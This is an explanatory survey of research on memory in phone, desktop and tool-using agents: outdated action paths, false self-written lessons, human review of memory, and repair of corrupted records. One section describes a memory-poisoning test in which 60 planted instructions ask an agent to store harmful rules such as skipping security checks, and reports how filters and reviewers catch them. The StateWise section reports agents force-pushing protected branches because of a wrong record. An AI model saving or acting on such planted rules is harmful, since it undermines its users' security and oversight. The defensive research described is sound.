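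This produces a map of screens connected by actions the explorer has carried out. If the explorer tries to go back and lands somewhere unexpected, it adds that connection to the map. After 600 steps in each of 20 apps, it had found an average of 148 screens per app, compared with 54 for the next best method.

A model then writes a user request to fit each route through the map and describes each step using the screen before it, the action, and the screen after it. No person has to demonstrate the task, and the path is correct for the version that the explorer used. However, on three phone benchmarks, the explorer reached the screens needed for only 74.1% of subtasks, so the rest had no usable path.

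For training, SAGE applies one of six operators to each path. Two of the operators preserve the path's meaning and four damage it. The table uses invented steps to show how they might change a path for turning off read receipts.

| Operator | Example of the resulting path | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | Open Settings, tap Privacy, switch off read receipts | FOLLOW |
| Reword | Go to the settings menu, choose the privacy page, disable receipts | FOLLOW |
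| Remove steps | Open Settings, switch off read receipts | PARTIAL |
| Replace later steps | Open Settings, tap Chats, choose a wallpaper | PARTIAL |
| Insert irrelevant steps | Open Settings, view a special offer, tap Privacy, switch off read receipts | PARTIAL |
| Substitute another goal | Open a group chat, tap its name, mute it | IGNORE |

Replacement steps and wrong-goal paths come from the same map as the correct path, so they are real routes and are harder to dismiss than random text.

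### Choosing a label before an action

The agent has to write one of the three labels before it acts. Its reasoning covers three checks:

- **Goal:** does the path serve what the user asked for?
- **History:** do the agent's actions so far fit the beginning of the path?
- **Screen:** does the current screen support the next suggested step?

The label is FOLLOW if all three checks pass and IGNORE if the goal check fails. Otherwise, it is PARTIAL, and the agent also lists which steps it trusts.

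Suppose the agent has opened Settings and sees buttons for Account, Privacy and Chats. With the unchanged path, it should write FOLLOW and tap Privacy. With the path that continues to Chats and a wallpaper, it should write PARTIAL, trust only the first step, and choose Privacy based on the user's request and the screen. With the path for muting a group, it should write IGNORE and again work out from the request and the screen that Privacy is the likely place. The correct action is the same each time, so a model can't do well in training by always copying the path it receives.

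The screen check is most useful when a step is missing. If the path goes straight from Settings to the read-receipts switch, the agent can see that the menu has no such switch. A plausible wrong turn is harder to catch, because the Chats button is on the menu. The agent then has to notice that the path ends at a wallpaper, or know that receipts are usually under Privacy.

Let x stand for the user's goal, the screen and the history, and π for the supplied path. SAGE splits the probability of an action a according to the label r:

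p(a | x, π) = Σ_r p(r | x, π) × p(a | x, π, r)

The probability of an action is the sum, over the three labels, of the label's probability times the action's probability given that label. Suppose that, with the wallpaper path, the model gives FOLLOW a probability of 0.2, PARTIAL 0.7 and IGNORE 0.1. If it taps Privacy 10%, 90% and 80% of the time under these labels, its overall probability of tapping Privacy is 0.02 + 0.63 + 0.08 = 0.73. The model writes one label and then an action, without calculating this sum. If it writes FOLLOW here, it will probably tap the wrong button.

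Training minimizes the loss

−log p(r* | x, π) − log p(a* | x, π, r*)

where r* is the correct label and a* the correct action. The operator determines the label, and the original path determines the action. A stronger model writes the reasoning that connects them, which the agent also learns to reproduce. That reasoning may contain mistakes, but they can't change the correct label or action.

### Results with damaged paths

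The main test compared SAGE with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to produce the correct action without showing it any paths. The test used 245 screens from the explored apps, and both models received the same paths. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B as changes in step success from the same model's score without a path.

| Supplied path | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
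| Correct | +13.06 | +20.41 |
| Reworded | +4.90 | +15.51 |
| Irrelevant steps inserted | +3.67 | +11.84 |
| Later steps altered | −3.67 | +8.16 |
| Steps removed | −1.63 | +8.98 |
| Wrong goal | −1.63 | +6.12 |

The three losses are small, at nine, four and four screens. If adding a path changed a fifth of the results, the standard error would be about 2.9 points. These paths may therefore have had little effect on the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Under the same assumption, SAGE's gains with altered and shortened paths are too large to be due to chance, and its gain with wrong-goal paths is borderline.

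Qwen3-VL-8B also shows the largest advantage for SAGE over ordinary fine-tuning among the five models tested. Qwen3-VL-4B gained from all six kinds of path with ordinary fine-tuning, by 8.4 points on average, and SAGE raised the average gain to 11.2 points. The advantage does seem to be general. When the developers divided the data in three other ways and tested four models, SAGE's average gain was larger in all 12 comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 10 of them.

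Surprisingly, even a path to the wrong goal helps. One possible reason is that paths within an app often begin the same way, so the wrong path can still contain the right next step. Another is that SAGE's training examples always include a path, so the model may score poorly without one, which would inflate all its gains. The results list only each model's gains over its own score without a path, so they don't show whether SAGE gets more steps right overall than an ordinarily fine-tuned agent with no path.

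In OS-SPEAR, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 27.5 points when it received an unrelated list of steps, compared with 1.63 points here after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the tested apps may explain some of the difference, as may the form of the paths, which describe the screen before and after each action.

### What the labels add

SAGE differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways at once. It shows the model supplied paths during training, teaches it to reason about them and requires a label. To isolate the labels, the developers trained another version with the same inputs, actions and written reasoning but no explicit labels. These are the average gains from supplied paths, over five models and three datasets:

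| Training | Average gain |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.08 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.34 |
| SAGE without labels | 5.59 |
| SAGE | 7.87 |

Labels therefore account for 2.28 points, or nearly half of the improvement over the original models. They helped in 12 of 15 model-dataset combinations. For Qwen3-VL-8B, however, they raised the average only from 7.70 to 8.07, so they explain little of this model's large advantage in the main test. Each average also includes correct and reworded paths, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from handling bad paths better.

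### Real updates and running tasks

The operators imitate updates, but the developers tested whether the labels worked on paths affected by real updates. People labeled a separate set of these paths, and four trained models then judged them. The models' score was F1, which combines precision (how often a label is right when the model uses it) with recall (the share of paths deserving the label that receive it).

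The models averaged 91.2% for FOLLOW. The paper reports averages of 58.8% for PARTIAL and 63.6% for IGNORE, although the four models' listed scores average 57.9% and 62.3%. The models are thus much better at recognizing a sound path than at deciding what to do with a damaged one. The FOLLOW score is hard to interpret, however, because the paper doesn't report how many paths should have received each label. If 80% should have been labeled FOLLOW, a model that gave every path that label would score 89%. The test also checks only the labels, not whether the agents then took the right actions.

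Supplied paths sometimes still lowered success when agents carried out tasks. The developers tested two 4-billion-parameter models on 144 tasks from three phone benchmarks, all in areas that the explorer had covered. The table shows how much supplied paths changed task success, in percentage points averaged over the six kinds of path.

| Model and training | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld |
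|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary | −6.80 | −10.32 | −6.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, SAGE | −2.60 | +0.31 | +7.70 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, ordinary | −7.66 | −1.52 | −2.34 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, SAGE | −1.70 | +1.26 | +5.22 |

SAGE improved every result, but on AndroidWorld both models would have done better with no path. Some of the "correct" paths may have been unsuitable, because the tasks didn't necessarily start from the same app state as the exploration. Damaged paths also count for two thirds of each average, but at least 44% of paths would still have been intact after the updates in the 176-task comparison. A deployed agent might therefore benefit more than these figures suggest.

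After ordinary fine-tuning, supplied paths raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on the single-step test by 8.4 points but lowered its success on all three sets of running tasks. In a running task, one mistake can take the agent to a screen that the path doesn't mention. A gain on recorded screens is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use imperfect paths in practice.

Wrong-goal paths were also difficult on unfamiliar data. The developers trained each of five models on one dataset and tested it on the other two, giving 30 results. Averaged over the six kinds of path, the gain was 6.81 points with SAGE and 3.19 with ordinary fine-tuning. For wrong-goal paths alone, there was a gain of 1.1 points with SAGE and a loss of 1.3 with ordinary fine-tuning (calculated from the published results). These paths still lowered SAGE's accuracy in 12 of the 30 results, and ordinary fine-tuning did better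 than SAGE in seven.

Wrong-goal paths lowered accuracy in eight of ten results when models trained on SAGE's own explored data were tested on the two public datasets. In the reverse direction, they raised accuracy in all ten. This may be because wrong-goal paths in the explored data contain useful opening steps. If so, some of SAGE's apparent ability to reject such paths comes from paths that were partly right.

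### Checking the screen before replaying an action

Developers can also put the check outside the model. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) stores successful runs as sequences of screens and actions. At each step, the system compares the text and structure of the current screen with those of the recorded one. If they match and the current screen has a counterpart to the recorded button, the system replays the action without calling the model.

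If a recorded step contains a detail from the old task, such as a contact's name, DeltaReplay replaces it with the one from the new task. If the screen doesn't match the expected point in the recording, a language model can choose among similar recorded steps or reject them all. When no step fits, the ordinary agent acts with the same prompt it would have had without memory, whereas a path that SAGE labels IGNORE stays in the prompt and can still influence the action.

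DeltaReplay raised success on 116 AndroidWorld tasks from 49.1% to 56.9% with Qwen3.8-Flash and from 43.1% to 53.4% with Qwen3-VL-30B. The gains were larger on 60 phone tasks from SPA-Bench, at 16.6 and 25.0 points respectively. But the SPA-Bench memory pooled successful runs from both models, including runs on the test tasks, so the weaker model could replay solutions that the stronger one had found. The AndroidWorld recordings all came from Qwen3.8-Flash, but were made on different instances of the tasks.

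The benefit of checking is clearest on 22 AndroidWorld tasks for which memory held a recording of the same kind of task with different details. Replaying the recordings unchanged completed 9.1% of the tasks, the agent without memory completed 63.6%, and DeltaReplay completed 86.4%. When Bai and colleagues removed DeltaReplay's screen check and its option to discard a recording, its success rate fell to 45.5%. Recordings that were accurate for the original task therefore greatly lowered success when the system replayed them unchanged, but raised it when the system corrected the details.

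Adding loosely related records to the prompt also lowered success. On 48 tasks where memory held only records of other tasks from the same app, success fell from 39.6% without memory to 25.0%. The prompting system added records at every step, however weak the match. DeltaReplay avoided this drop and reached 41.7%, only one task more than without memory.

DeltaReplay's experiments never changed the app versions, so the results don't measure how well it handles updates. If an update moves or removes a recorded button, the system leaves that step to the ordinary agent. It finds recordings through the benchmark's task identifiers, which a real user's request wouldn't include. A language model judged success, and it agreed with AndroidWorld's own checkers on 91.5% of the attempts that both could score.

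*MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler check in a system designed mainly for speed. When the agent first clicks a button, the system saves the button's position and content. Before repeating the click in a later task, it checks that position and discards the stored action if the content has changed. This would catch a button that has moved, but it would also discard a step that was still useful. It would miss a button that looks the same but now leads elsewhere, the failure that was so common in REBASE.

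MobiAgent has a second safeguard for such cases. If the screen after a replayed action differs greatly from the recorded one, the model takes over and usually goes back. Zhang and colleagues write that wrongly reused actions therefore don't ultimately cause a task to fail. That seems too optimistic for actions that going back can't undo, such as sending a message.

In tests where users spread their requests evenly over many tasks, MobiAgent replayed 30% to 60% of actions. When 80% of requests fell on 20% of the tasks, it replayed 60% to 85%. More than 99% of the replayed actions were correct, and complex tasks such as ordering food ran two to three times as fast. These tests didn't compare app versions either, so they don't show whether replay stays this accurate after an app changes.

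Memory systems can also favor newer records. In MAGNET, Sun and colleagues rank records by their age and by how often and how recently the system has retrieved them. A record can be retrieved without having worked, so a frequently retrieved but outdated path could keep a high rank. MAGNET completed 42.62% of phone tasks and Agent S completed 40.98%. Those percentages fit a test of 61 tasks, which would make the difference one task.

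REBASE is the only one of these replay systems with results on real updates. It checks that the recorded button exists before an action and that the expected screen appears after it, so an outdated step can mislead the agent for one action instead of three. To repair the path, the phone sends a stronger model in the cloud a description of what changed, and that model finds a new action and tests it on a virtual phone. If the cloud gets the new version first, it can prepare repairs before the agent runs into the problem.

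With these checks and repairs, success on the updated apps rose from 37.6% to 93.8%, about the same as with newly recorded paths. When Wu and colleagues sent the phone's model written advice instead of a repaired action, success was 13.3 points lower. They conclude that the small model is better at replaying an action than at interpreting advice about a repair. SAGE requires models of similar size to do that kind of interpretation at every step, but needs no cloud model once training is finished. In the three apps whose new version the cloud couldn't obtain, success was 56.4% when the phone only checked each step, compared with 88.0% when it could also request repairs. Refusing to follow outdated steps may still bring some benefit by itself, since the agent with no stored paths completed 47.7% of tasks, but that figure covers all nine apps rather than these three.

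## Human checking of memory an agent wrote itself (VerificAgent)

An agent's memory can be false from the start, even without an app update or an attacker. After a failed attempt, many agents write a note about what went wrong and read it before trying again. Suppose an agent looks for the read-receipts switch under Chats until it runs out of steps. The useful lesson is that the switch isn't under Chats. If the agent instead writes that the app has no such switch, it may give up on later attempts before opening Privacy, where the switch is.

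*VERIFICAGENT* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system, usually written VerificAgent, in which people correct such notes before an agent relies on them.

### How false lessons form

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied false lessons in agents that use Reflexion. In this method, a language model writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads its earlier reflections before the next. They examined old logs of GPT-3.5 attempting household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation with no screen to operate. The agent saw how the simulation responded to each action, but at the end it learned only whether it had succeeded.

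Of the 134 tasks, 50 took more than one attempt. To find the ones where the agent was stuck on a single explanation, the researchers calculated a repetition rate:

RRR = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

A near copy is a reflection whose text is at least 85% similar to another's. In 16 of the 50 tasks, the near-copy rate was 0.5 or higher. None of the 121 reflections on those tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task before every attempt.

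A result this uniform could also arise if the researchers had matched the old logs to the wrong tasks, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. Some reflections named the right destination but the wrong object, so a complete mismatch seems less likely.

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the reflections caused the failures by rerunning the 16 tasks and erasing the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections now took one. The agent failed the other 14 in all ten attempts, so false reflections were not its only problem. How it had done on those 14 with memory is unclear, because the paper lists 2 to 14 attempts to solve tasks in the original runs but counts none of the tasks as solved within ten.

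The researchers blame vague feedback for reflections getting stuck. On programming tasks, where a failed test shows exactly which check went wrong, this happened in 4 of 23 cases (17%). The figure was 32% in ALFWorld and 82% on a set of online shopping tasks, where the agent received only an overall result. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

As a remedy, software extracted failed and repeated actions from the log and gave them to the model as it wrote each reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task, which may be enough to explain why the model named the right object. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, only one more than with no memory.

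A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 reflections without this help but solved only two of the tasks. Stronger models may therefore avoid this error and still learn little from their failures.

### Misremembering during a task

Agents that operate a screen also misremember what they have just seen. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 phone agents on 128 tasks in 26 apps. Most tasks require the agent to remember information from one screen and use it on another, such as finding two share prices and then using them in the calculator.

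The agents failed 1,265 of their 1,408 first attempts, mostly (72.3%) because they ran out of steps. The researchers used an automated judge to sort 343 other failures by cause, and attributed 58.9% of them to "memory hallucination". That is about 202, or 16% of all failures.

Memory hallucination covers three kinds of mistake: the agent retains only some of the information it needs, loses track of what remains to be done, or does the steps correctly but reports the wrong result. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B encountered an Apple share price of $226.91 but later used $143.92 in a calculation. Another agent, M3A, opened a list of nine apps and copied only four of them into a note.

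These mistakes occur within a single task, so the 58.9% doesn't measure how often agents save false lessons, but it does suggest that an agent's own account of an attempt is a poor basis for a lesson. Keeping the original record helps, as M3A's success rate rose from 32.8% to 51.6% when it could use the full conversation history from the current task.

Uncorrected memory from earlier attempts can still be useful. On a sample of 40 tasks, Agent S2 completed 45% within three attempts with long-term memory and 25% without it. On the full benchmark, Agent S2 gained 21.9 points between its first and third attempts. The researchers credit long-term memory for this gain, but most of it probably came from having more attempts, since an agent called T3A gained 19.5 points without long-term memory.

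### How VerificAgent builds its memory

VerificAgent starts with a short set of notes that experts have written about a program. The agent then practices on training tasks and adds its own lessons. For each task T_i with opening screenshot S_i, the system does the following:

P_i = Plan(T_i, S_i, K, M_i)

α_i = Analyze(τ_i, P_i, g_i)

M_{i+1} = Update(M_i, α_i)

The memory is a list of tips, such as how to select all the text in a box before formatting it, and it starts empty. GPT-4o, a language model, writes a plan using the expert notes and the current memory. A computer-use agent carries out the plan, and an automatic grader scores the result 1 or 0. GPT-4o then compares the screenshots with the plan, writes an analysis of what went right or wrong, and merges it into the memory.

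The grader gives the model no reason for a failure, much as in ALFWorld. The screenshots provide more evidence, but the model still has to infer which step caused the failure.

After training, experts read the whole memory and delete or correct false entries. The developers then freeze it, so the agent can read it during later tasks but can't add to it.

The experts found several plausible-sounding mistakes in the memory for the web version of PowerPoint. One tip was to enter the number of rows and columns in a dialog when inserting a table, but there is no such dialog. Another gave a keyboard shortcut for bullet points that doesn't work. A third was to press Alt to move through the ribbon (the toolbar at the top of the window), which works only in the desktop program. That tip may have come from what the model learned about PowerPoint in training rather than from a misread attempt.

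Small corrections can matter. In one task, the agent had to turn some text orange. The original tip was to click the Font Color button, but the full palette opens only from the small arrow beside it. With the corrected tip, the agent included the arrow in its plan and completed the task.

### Adding memory and correcting it

Nguyen, Desai and colleagues tested two agents, OpenAI's computer-use-preview and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on 64 office tasks adapted from OSWorld. The tasks used the web versions of PowerPoint (36 tasks), Word (18) and Excel (10). The table shows how many each agent completed. The totals for all 64 tasks are calculated from the published averages and failure shares, assuming every failure received a label.

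| Agent and tasks | No memory | Learned memory | Corrected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer-use-preview, PowerPoint (36) | 9 (25.0%) | 17 (47.2%) | 19 (52.8%) |
| computer-use-preview, all (64) | 14 (21.9%) | 23 (35.9%) | 28 (43.8%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all (64) | 1 or 2 | 8 (12.5%) | 14 (21.9%) |

The paper emphasizes a 111% relative improvement in PowerPoint, from 25.0% to 52.8%. This amounts to ten additional tasks, of which the agent gained eight by using the learned memory before anyone had corrected it, and two more after the correction.

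A difference of two tasks is very weak evidence that correction helps. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 32% to 63% with learned memory and 37% to 68% with corrected memory. Even if correction changed the outcome of only those two tasks, both changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time.

Correction looks more useful across all three programs, where computer-use-preview completed five more tasks with it and UI-TARS six more. UI-TARS gained about as much from correction as it had from the learned memory. Neither result is conclusive by itself. The gain of five falls just short of significance at the 5% level even if correction caused no new failures, and the gain of six reaches it only in that case. The evidence is somewhat stronger because both agents improved, although they attempted the same tasks.

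The first gain, eight more PowerPoint tasks completed, is better supported. It is statistically significant as long as the agent with memory failed no more than two tasks that it had completed without memory. But the agent without memory also had no expert notes and no separate planning model, so the gain could have come from any of the three. Testing the agent with the planner and the expert notes but an empty memory would show how much the learned lessons add.

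Both agents are also weak by current standards, and stronger ones would probably gain less from tips on where to find a button.

### The remaining failures

The researchers sorted the failures into three groups. Memory errors are failures due to missing or false knowledge. In planning errors, the language model has the right knowledge but writes the wrong steps. In execution errors, the plan is correct but the agent carries it out badly. These are the counts implied by the published percentages:

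| Agent and memory | Memory errors | Planning errors | Execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer-use-preview, learned | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| computer-use-preview, corrected | 0 | 14 | 22 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, learned | 18 | 11 | 27 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, corrected | 0 | 21 | 29 |

The researchers assume that corrected memory contains no mistakes or gaps, so memory errors fall to zero by definition. The number of successes is more informative. With learned memory, the two agents had 34 failures attributed to memory, but correction produced only 11 more successes. On net, planning or execution errors replaced about two thirds of the memory errors.

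With corrected memory, execution errors made up 61% of the remaining failures for computer-use-preview (95% interval roughly 45% to 75%) and 58% for UI-TARS (roughly 44% to 71%). In one of these failures, the plan was to make some titles black, but the agent chose white.

One of the planning errors shows a limit of correcting memory. When the task was to move a table to the bottom of a slide, the planning model suggested cutting the table and pasting it lower down, although the experts had already identified this advice as false. Correcting an entry evidently doesn't remove the same idea from what the model learned in training. This failure could just as well count as a lack of knowledge, so the distinction between memory errors and planning errors isn't clear-cut.

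### Harmful instructions in memory

Human review may also catch entries that an attacker wants the agent to save. Nguyen, Desai and colleagues wrote 60 instructions, each asking the agent to remember a harmful rule for future work, such as skipping a security check. These covered ten areas, including file handling, access controls and communication. They counted an attack as successful if the rule was still in memory after the task.

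First, one automatic filter kept only information relevant to the task, and a second removed phrases that would change the agent's general behavior. Thirteen of the 60 rules (22%) got past both filters, and human reviewers then found and removed them all.

The filters may have missed more than 13 harmful rules. A rule counted as surviving only if the stored text differed from the original by at most two characters. In VerificAgent, a language model rewrites the memory after every task, so a harmful rule that the model reworded would have counted as blocked. The study also doesn't report whether an agent would have acted on the rules.

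Human review caught all 13 harmful rules, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A reviewer who missed one harmful rule in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time. Most of the rules were also openly dangerous. A false tip about a menu is harder to spot because it looks just like a true one, and attackers can disguise a harmful step in the same way.

### The cost of human review

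In an internal study of ten memories, experienced reviewers took about an hour to read a 50-entry memory in a spreadsheet, or 72 seconds per entry. Review took seven minutes, or 8.4 seconds per entry, with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases and let reviewers accept or edit an entry with one click.

The study reports how quickly people worked with the tool but not how many mistakes they caught. Reviewers may pay less attention to phrases that the tool doesn't highlight. In 8.4 seconds, a reviewer can reject a rule about disabling security warnings but would barely have time to open PowerPoint and try a keyboard shortcut.

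Review also takes more time if the agent keeps learning. VerificAgent estimates that a deployed assistant could produce thousands of memory entries a day. At 8.4 seconds each, one person would need seven hours to review 3,000 entries. The paper suggests checking samples or checking the riskiest entries first, though a single harmful rule in an unchecked entry could affect many later tasks.

Freezing the memory avoids this daily work and prevents new false lessons from entering. It also stops the agent from learning anything useful after deployment, and the stored tips can still go out of date when an app is updated. All the PowerPoint tests used the "Classic Ribbon" layout, so the study doesn't show how well the tips work in the program's other layout. After an update, somebody would have to check the memory again, and until then the agent would rely on tips that experts had approved for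 an older version.

### Testing a memory before saving it

Software can check some kinds of memory. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns each successful run into a small program of screen checks and actions. Before saving the program, the system resets the environment and runs the program from the beginning. It saves the program only if this run finishes without an error and the benchmark's grader confirms success.

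The second condition catches programs that appear to work but don't. One program for adding a contact filled in the form and pressed Save without any error, but no contact appeared in the address book.

Li had agents attempt the same tasks twice, first with an empty store and then with the programs from the first round. The table shows the average change in the number of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | With the check | Without the check |
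|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (15 tasks) | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (6 tasks) | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (12 tasks) | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the check, the agents did worse the second time on all three benchmarks because they reused faulty programs. The samples are small, but the check improved the result in 13 of 14 paired runs and tied in the other. On WebArena, it rejected about 83% of the programs and often left the agent with nothing to reuse. When PreAct let the agent start from scratch in those cases, the loss shrank to 1.0 task.

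The check added 162% to the time of the original run on phones and 217% on desktops, though this extra time is needed only once per program. It also requires a task that can be safely repeated, which excludes sending a message or making a payment. Finally, it requires a grader with access to the correct result, which ordinary user requests don't include.

PreAct can test a complete procedure, but VerificAgent's memory consists of general tips. A developer could test the bullet-point shortcut by pressing the keys in a blank presentation. Advice to prefer shortcuts over mouse clicks is harder to test because it has no single correct result. Human review is therefore most useful for general advice and for actions that are unsafe to repeat.

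Reviewers can work faster if each memory comes with its evidence. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that writes code for recommendation systems and proposes memories for people to approve. Each proposal lists the tasks the memory came from, the supporting code and measurements, and the conditions under which the memory applies. The agent checks whether those conditions fit its current task before using an approved memory.

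For PowerPoint, such a record could include the program version, the ribbon layout and screenshots of the step working. A reviewer could then check a tip against the screenshots without repeating the step. After an update, developers could automatically retest the tips recorded on the old version and send reviewers only those that failed or could not be tested safely.

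## Wrong records and out-of-date experience in tool-using agents (StateWise and Experience Rot)

Some of the clearest experiments on faulty memory use agents that never see a screen. The agents in StateWise work on code, and those in Experience Rot manage calendars, task lists and email. Both call tools by sending a program a structured command and getting text back. This lets researchers change one stored record while keeping the task, tools and other records the same, so a clear change in results must come from that record.

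Tool-using and computer-use agents both receive records as text, so computer-use agents probably also tend to trust bad ones. Their chance of catching the mistake may differ, however. After creating an event, a computer-use agent may see on the screen that it has no guests, whereas a tool may return only a confirmation that it accepted the command.

### One wrong record

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running on GPT-5.6-sol a store of records about its working environment. For example, a record might show whether a branch (a separate line of work on the code) is protected against overwriting. If the record wrongly marks a protected branch as unprotected, the agent may force-push, which replaces the branch's history. If the record were correct, the agent would open a pull request, which lets other people review the change first.

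The main test had 150 cases, of which 125 required an action and 25 required the agent to stop safely. Overall correctness is the share of all cases that end with the required outcome and no safety violation. Act completion is the same share among the 125 cases that require an action. The unsafe action rate is the share of all cases with at least one safety violation.

| Target record | Overall correctness | Act completion | Unsafe action rate |
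|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0.0% |

With one corrupted record, the agent violated a safety rule in 64 cases. Removing the record cut that to 14 but raised the number of completed actions only from 34 to 44 out of 125, so it mostly turned unsafe failures into safe ones (counts calculated from the published percentages).

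Removing wrong records helped little with the tasks themselves because many of them depend on what the records should contain. A screen agent can often recover a missing fact by opening a menu, so removal may harm it less. In the REBASE experiment on app updates, phone agents did better with no stored paths than with outdated ones.

These results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary work. To find real examples, Peng and colleagues had a language model search 100 coding sessions for outdated facts that led to later problems. It found 60 candidates, and 40 remained after a check of the conversations. Most of the sessions came from one family of agents.

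### Repairing the record before acting

StateWise steps in after the agent has proposed an action but before it carries it out. It first looks for the records that the proposal depends on. Let P be the agent's planner, T the task, S the retrieved records and a the proposed action. StateWise removes or changes a single record r, which gives an altered set S_r, and has the agent plan again. The record is decision-critical if

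P(T, S_r) ≠ a

In the branch example, the protection record is decision-critical because changing it switches the plan from a force-push to a pull request. Changing a record about the Python version would probably not change the plan. A correct record can also be decision-critical, because the test measures a record's influence on the plan rather than its truth.

StateWise then checks whether each decision-critical record is still valid, using the record's age, source and scope and any conflicting evidence. If that isn't enough to decide, it runs read-only checks for facts that software can observe and asks the developer about intent. It then labels the record valid, defective or unresolved.

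If the record is defective, StateWise replaces its value in the store and keeps the old value and the new evidence as history. The correction applies only to the project or environment that the evidence covers. The agent plans again, and a separate check compares the new action with the corrected records and the safety rules. If an important record is still unresolved, the agent stops.

With StateWise, the agent got 140 of the 150 corrupted cases right, 19 more than the plain agent did with a correct record. StateWise must therefore do more than undo the corruption. The developer's simulated answers may have supplied information that the plain agent lacked.

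With simpler safeguards, the agent still got most cases wrong. Asking for approval before each action eliminated safety violations, but refusing a bad action doesn't give the agent a better one. The agent got only 36.0% of cases right overall, or 40.7% when the request explained the reason for the action. Telling the agent to inspect the current workspace also helped little. It did so in 105 of 150 cases, but got only 42.0% right and acted unsafely in 15.3%. StateWise got 88.7% right in the same comparison.

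The corrections also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace after each task and kept only the memory. After StateWise had a chance to repair the record in the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks. It completed 91.7% with a record that was correct from the start and 1.0% with a wrong record that was left unrepaired.

When the validity check was removed from StateWise, act completion fell to zero and overall correctness to about 15%, well below the plain agent's 38.7%. This is probably because StateWise blocks any action that depends on an unresolved record, and without the check no records get resolved. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much checking would help an agent that could still act.

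Each test case had only one faulty record, whereas real stores may contain several that conflict. Developers also have to specify which records are relevant to which part of an action and how to verify them. For a screen agent, they might specify that the Privacy page shows the current read-receipts setting.

### Deleting a memory after the damage

An agent may already have used a bad memory by the time anyone notices it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to recover from this in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. In each case, a faulty memory had changed the final answer. Every repair method received a list of the faulty records, so the comparison does not cover the added problem of finding them.

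Their method uses a log of which memories each claim, plan and tool call relied on. It deletes the faulty memories, traces what followed from them and redoes the affected steps that matter to the answer. A step can stay if evidence unrelated to the fault also supports it.

The researchers also tested whether the error came back when the agent answered the same request again using the repaired memory. The "right both times" column below combines their two published rates.

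| Repair | Right at first | Right both times | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Language model judges what to repair | 77.3% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace and redo affected steps | 85.3% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Redo every step | 84.0% | 78% | 24.0 |

Deletion did badly because it left the claims and tool results that the agent had already derived from the memory, and it often removed good memories too. Tracing gave the best first answer, but the error returned in 26.6% of the recovered cases. The rate was highest, at 78.1%, for stale records, which had survived a failed update or deletion. If the agent will use its memory again, redoing more of the work may be worthwhile.

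Correcting an agent's history can make its later work less accurate if the error remains in the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a grid, edited the history and let another model continue. Rewriting the history to show the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the grid, lowered the share of remaining entries the model got right from 50% with the unedited history to 44%. In another version, a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised the share from 51% with a neutral note to 66%.

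The model could see the correct value in both versions, so having the answer wasn't enough. A clean history gives the model no reason to fix the entry, which probably explains some of the loss. But most of the loss was on other entries, and the researchers have no explanation for that. The truthful note also contained a verified answer, which a real memory system might not have.

In a second experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used everyday apps through code. When a change had not taken effect, they completed an average of 28% of tasks after a false confirmation, compared with 45% after an accurate error message. When the change had taken effect, they completed 38% after a false error message, compared with 49% after an accurate confirmation. When the task was to add a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it twice in 51% of runs after the false error, compared with 4% after the accurate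 confirmation. A screen agent with a similar false record might send the same message twice.

The two messages differed in wording as well as accuracy, which may explain some of the effect. Still, the result suggests that a false record of completion, such as a note that read receipts are already off, can do more harm over a whole task than such records did on single steps in OS-SPEAR.

Another problem with automatic deletion is deciding what is out of date. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that a method of selecting memories can help if the system reliably identifies which ones are current, but can do harm if it doesn't.

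### Experience with a tool that has changed

A record that was correct when written can still mislead an agent later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose experience was correct until a tool changed without warning. Screen agents face the same problem when an update changes an app's interface.

In one test, an agent creates a calendar event and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". If the agent uses the old name again, the service accepts the command, ignores the unknown field and saves an event with no participants. It sends the same reply as for a correct command. Other changes affect only the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest.

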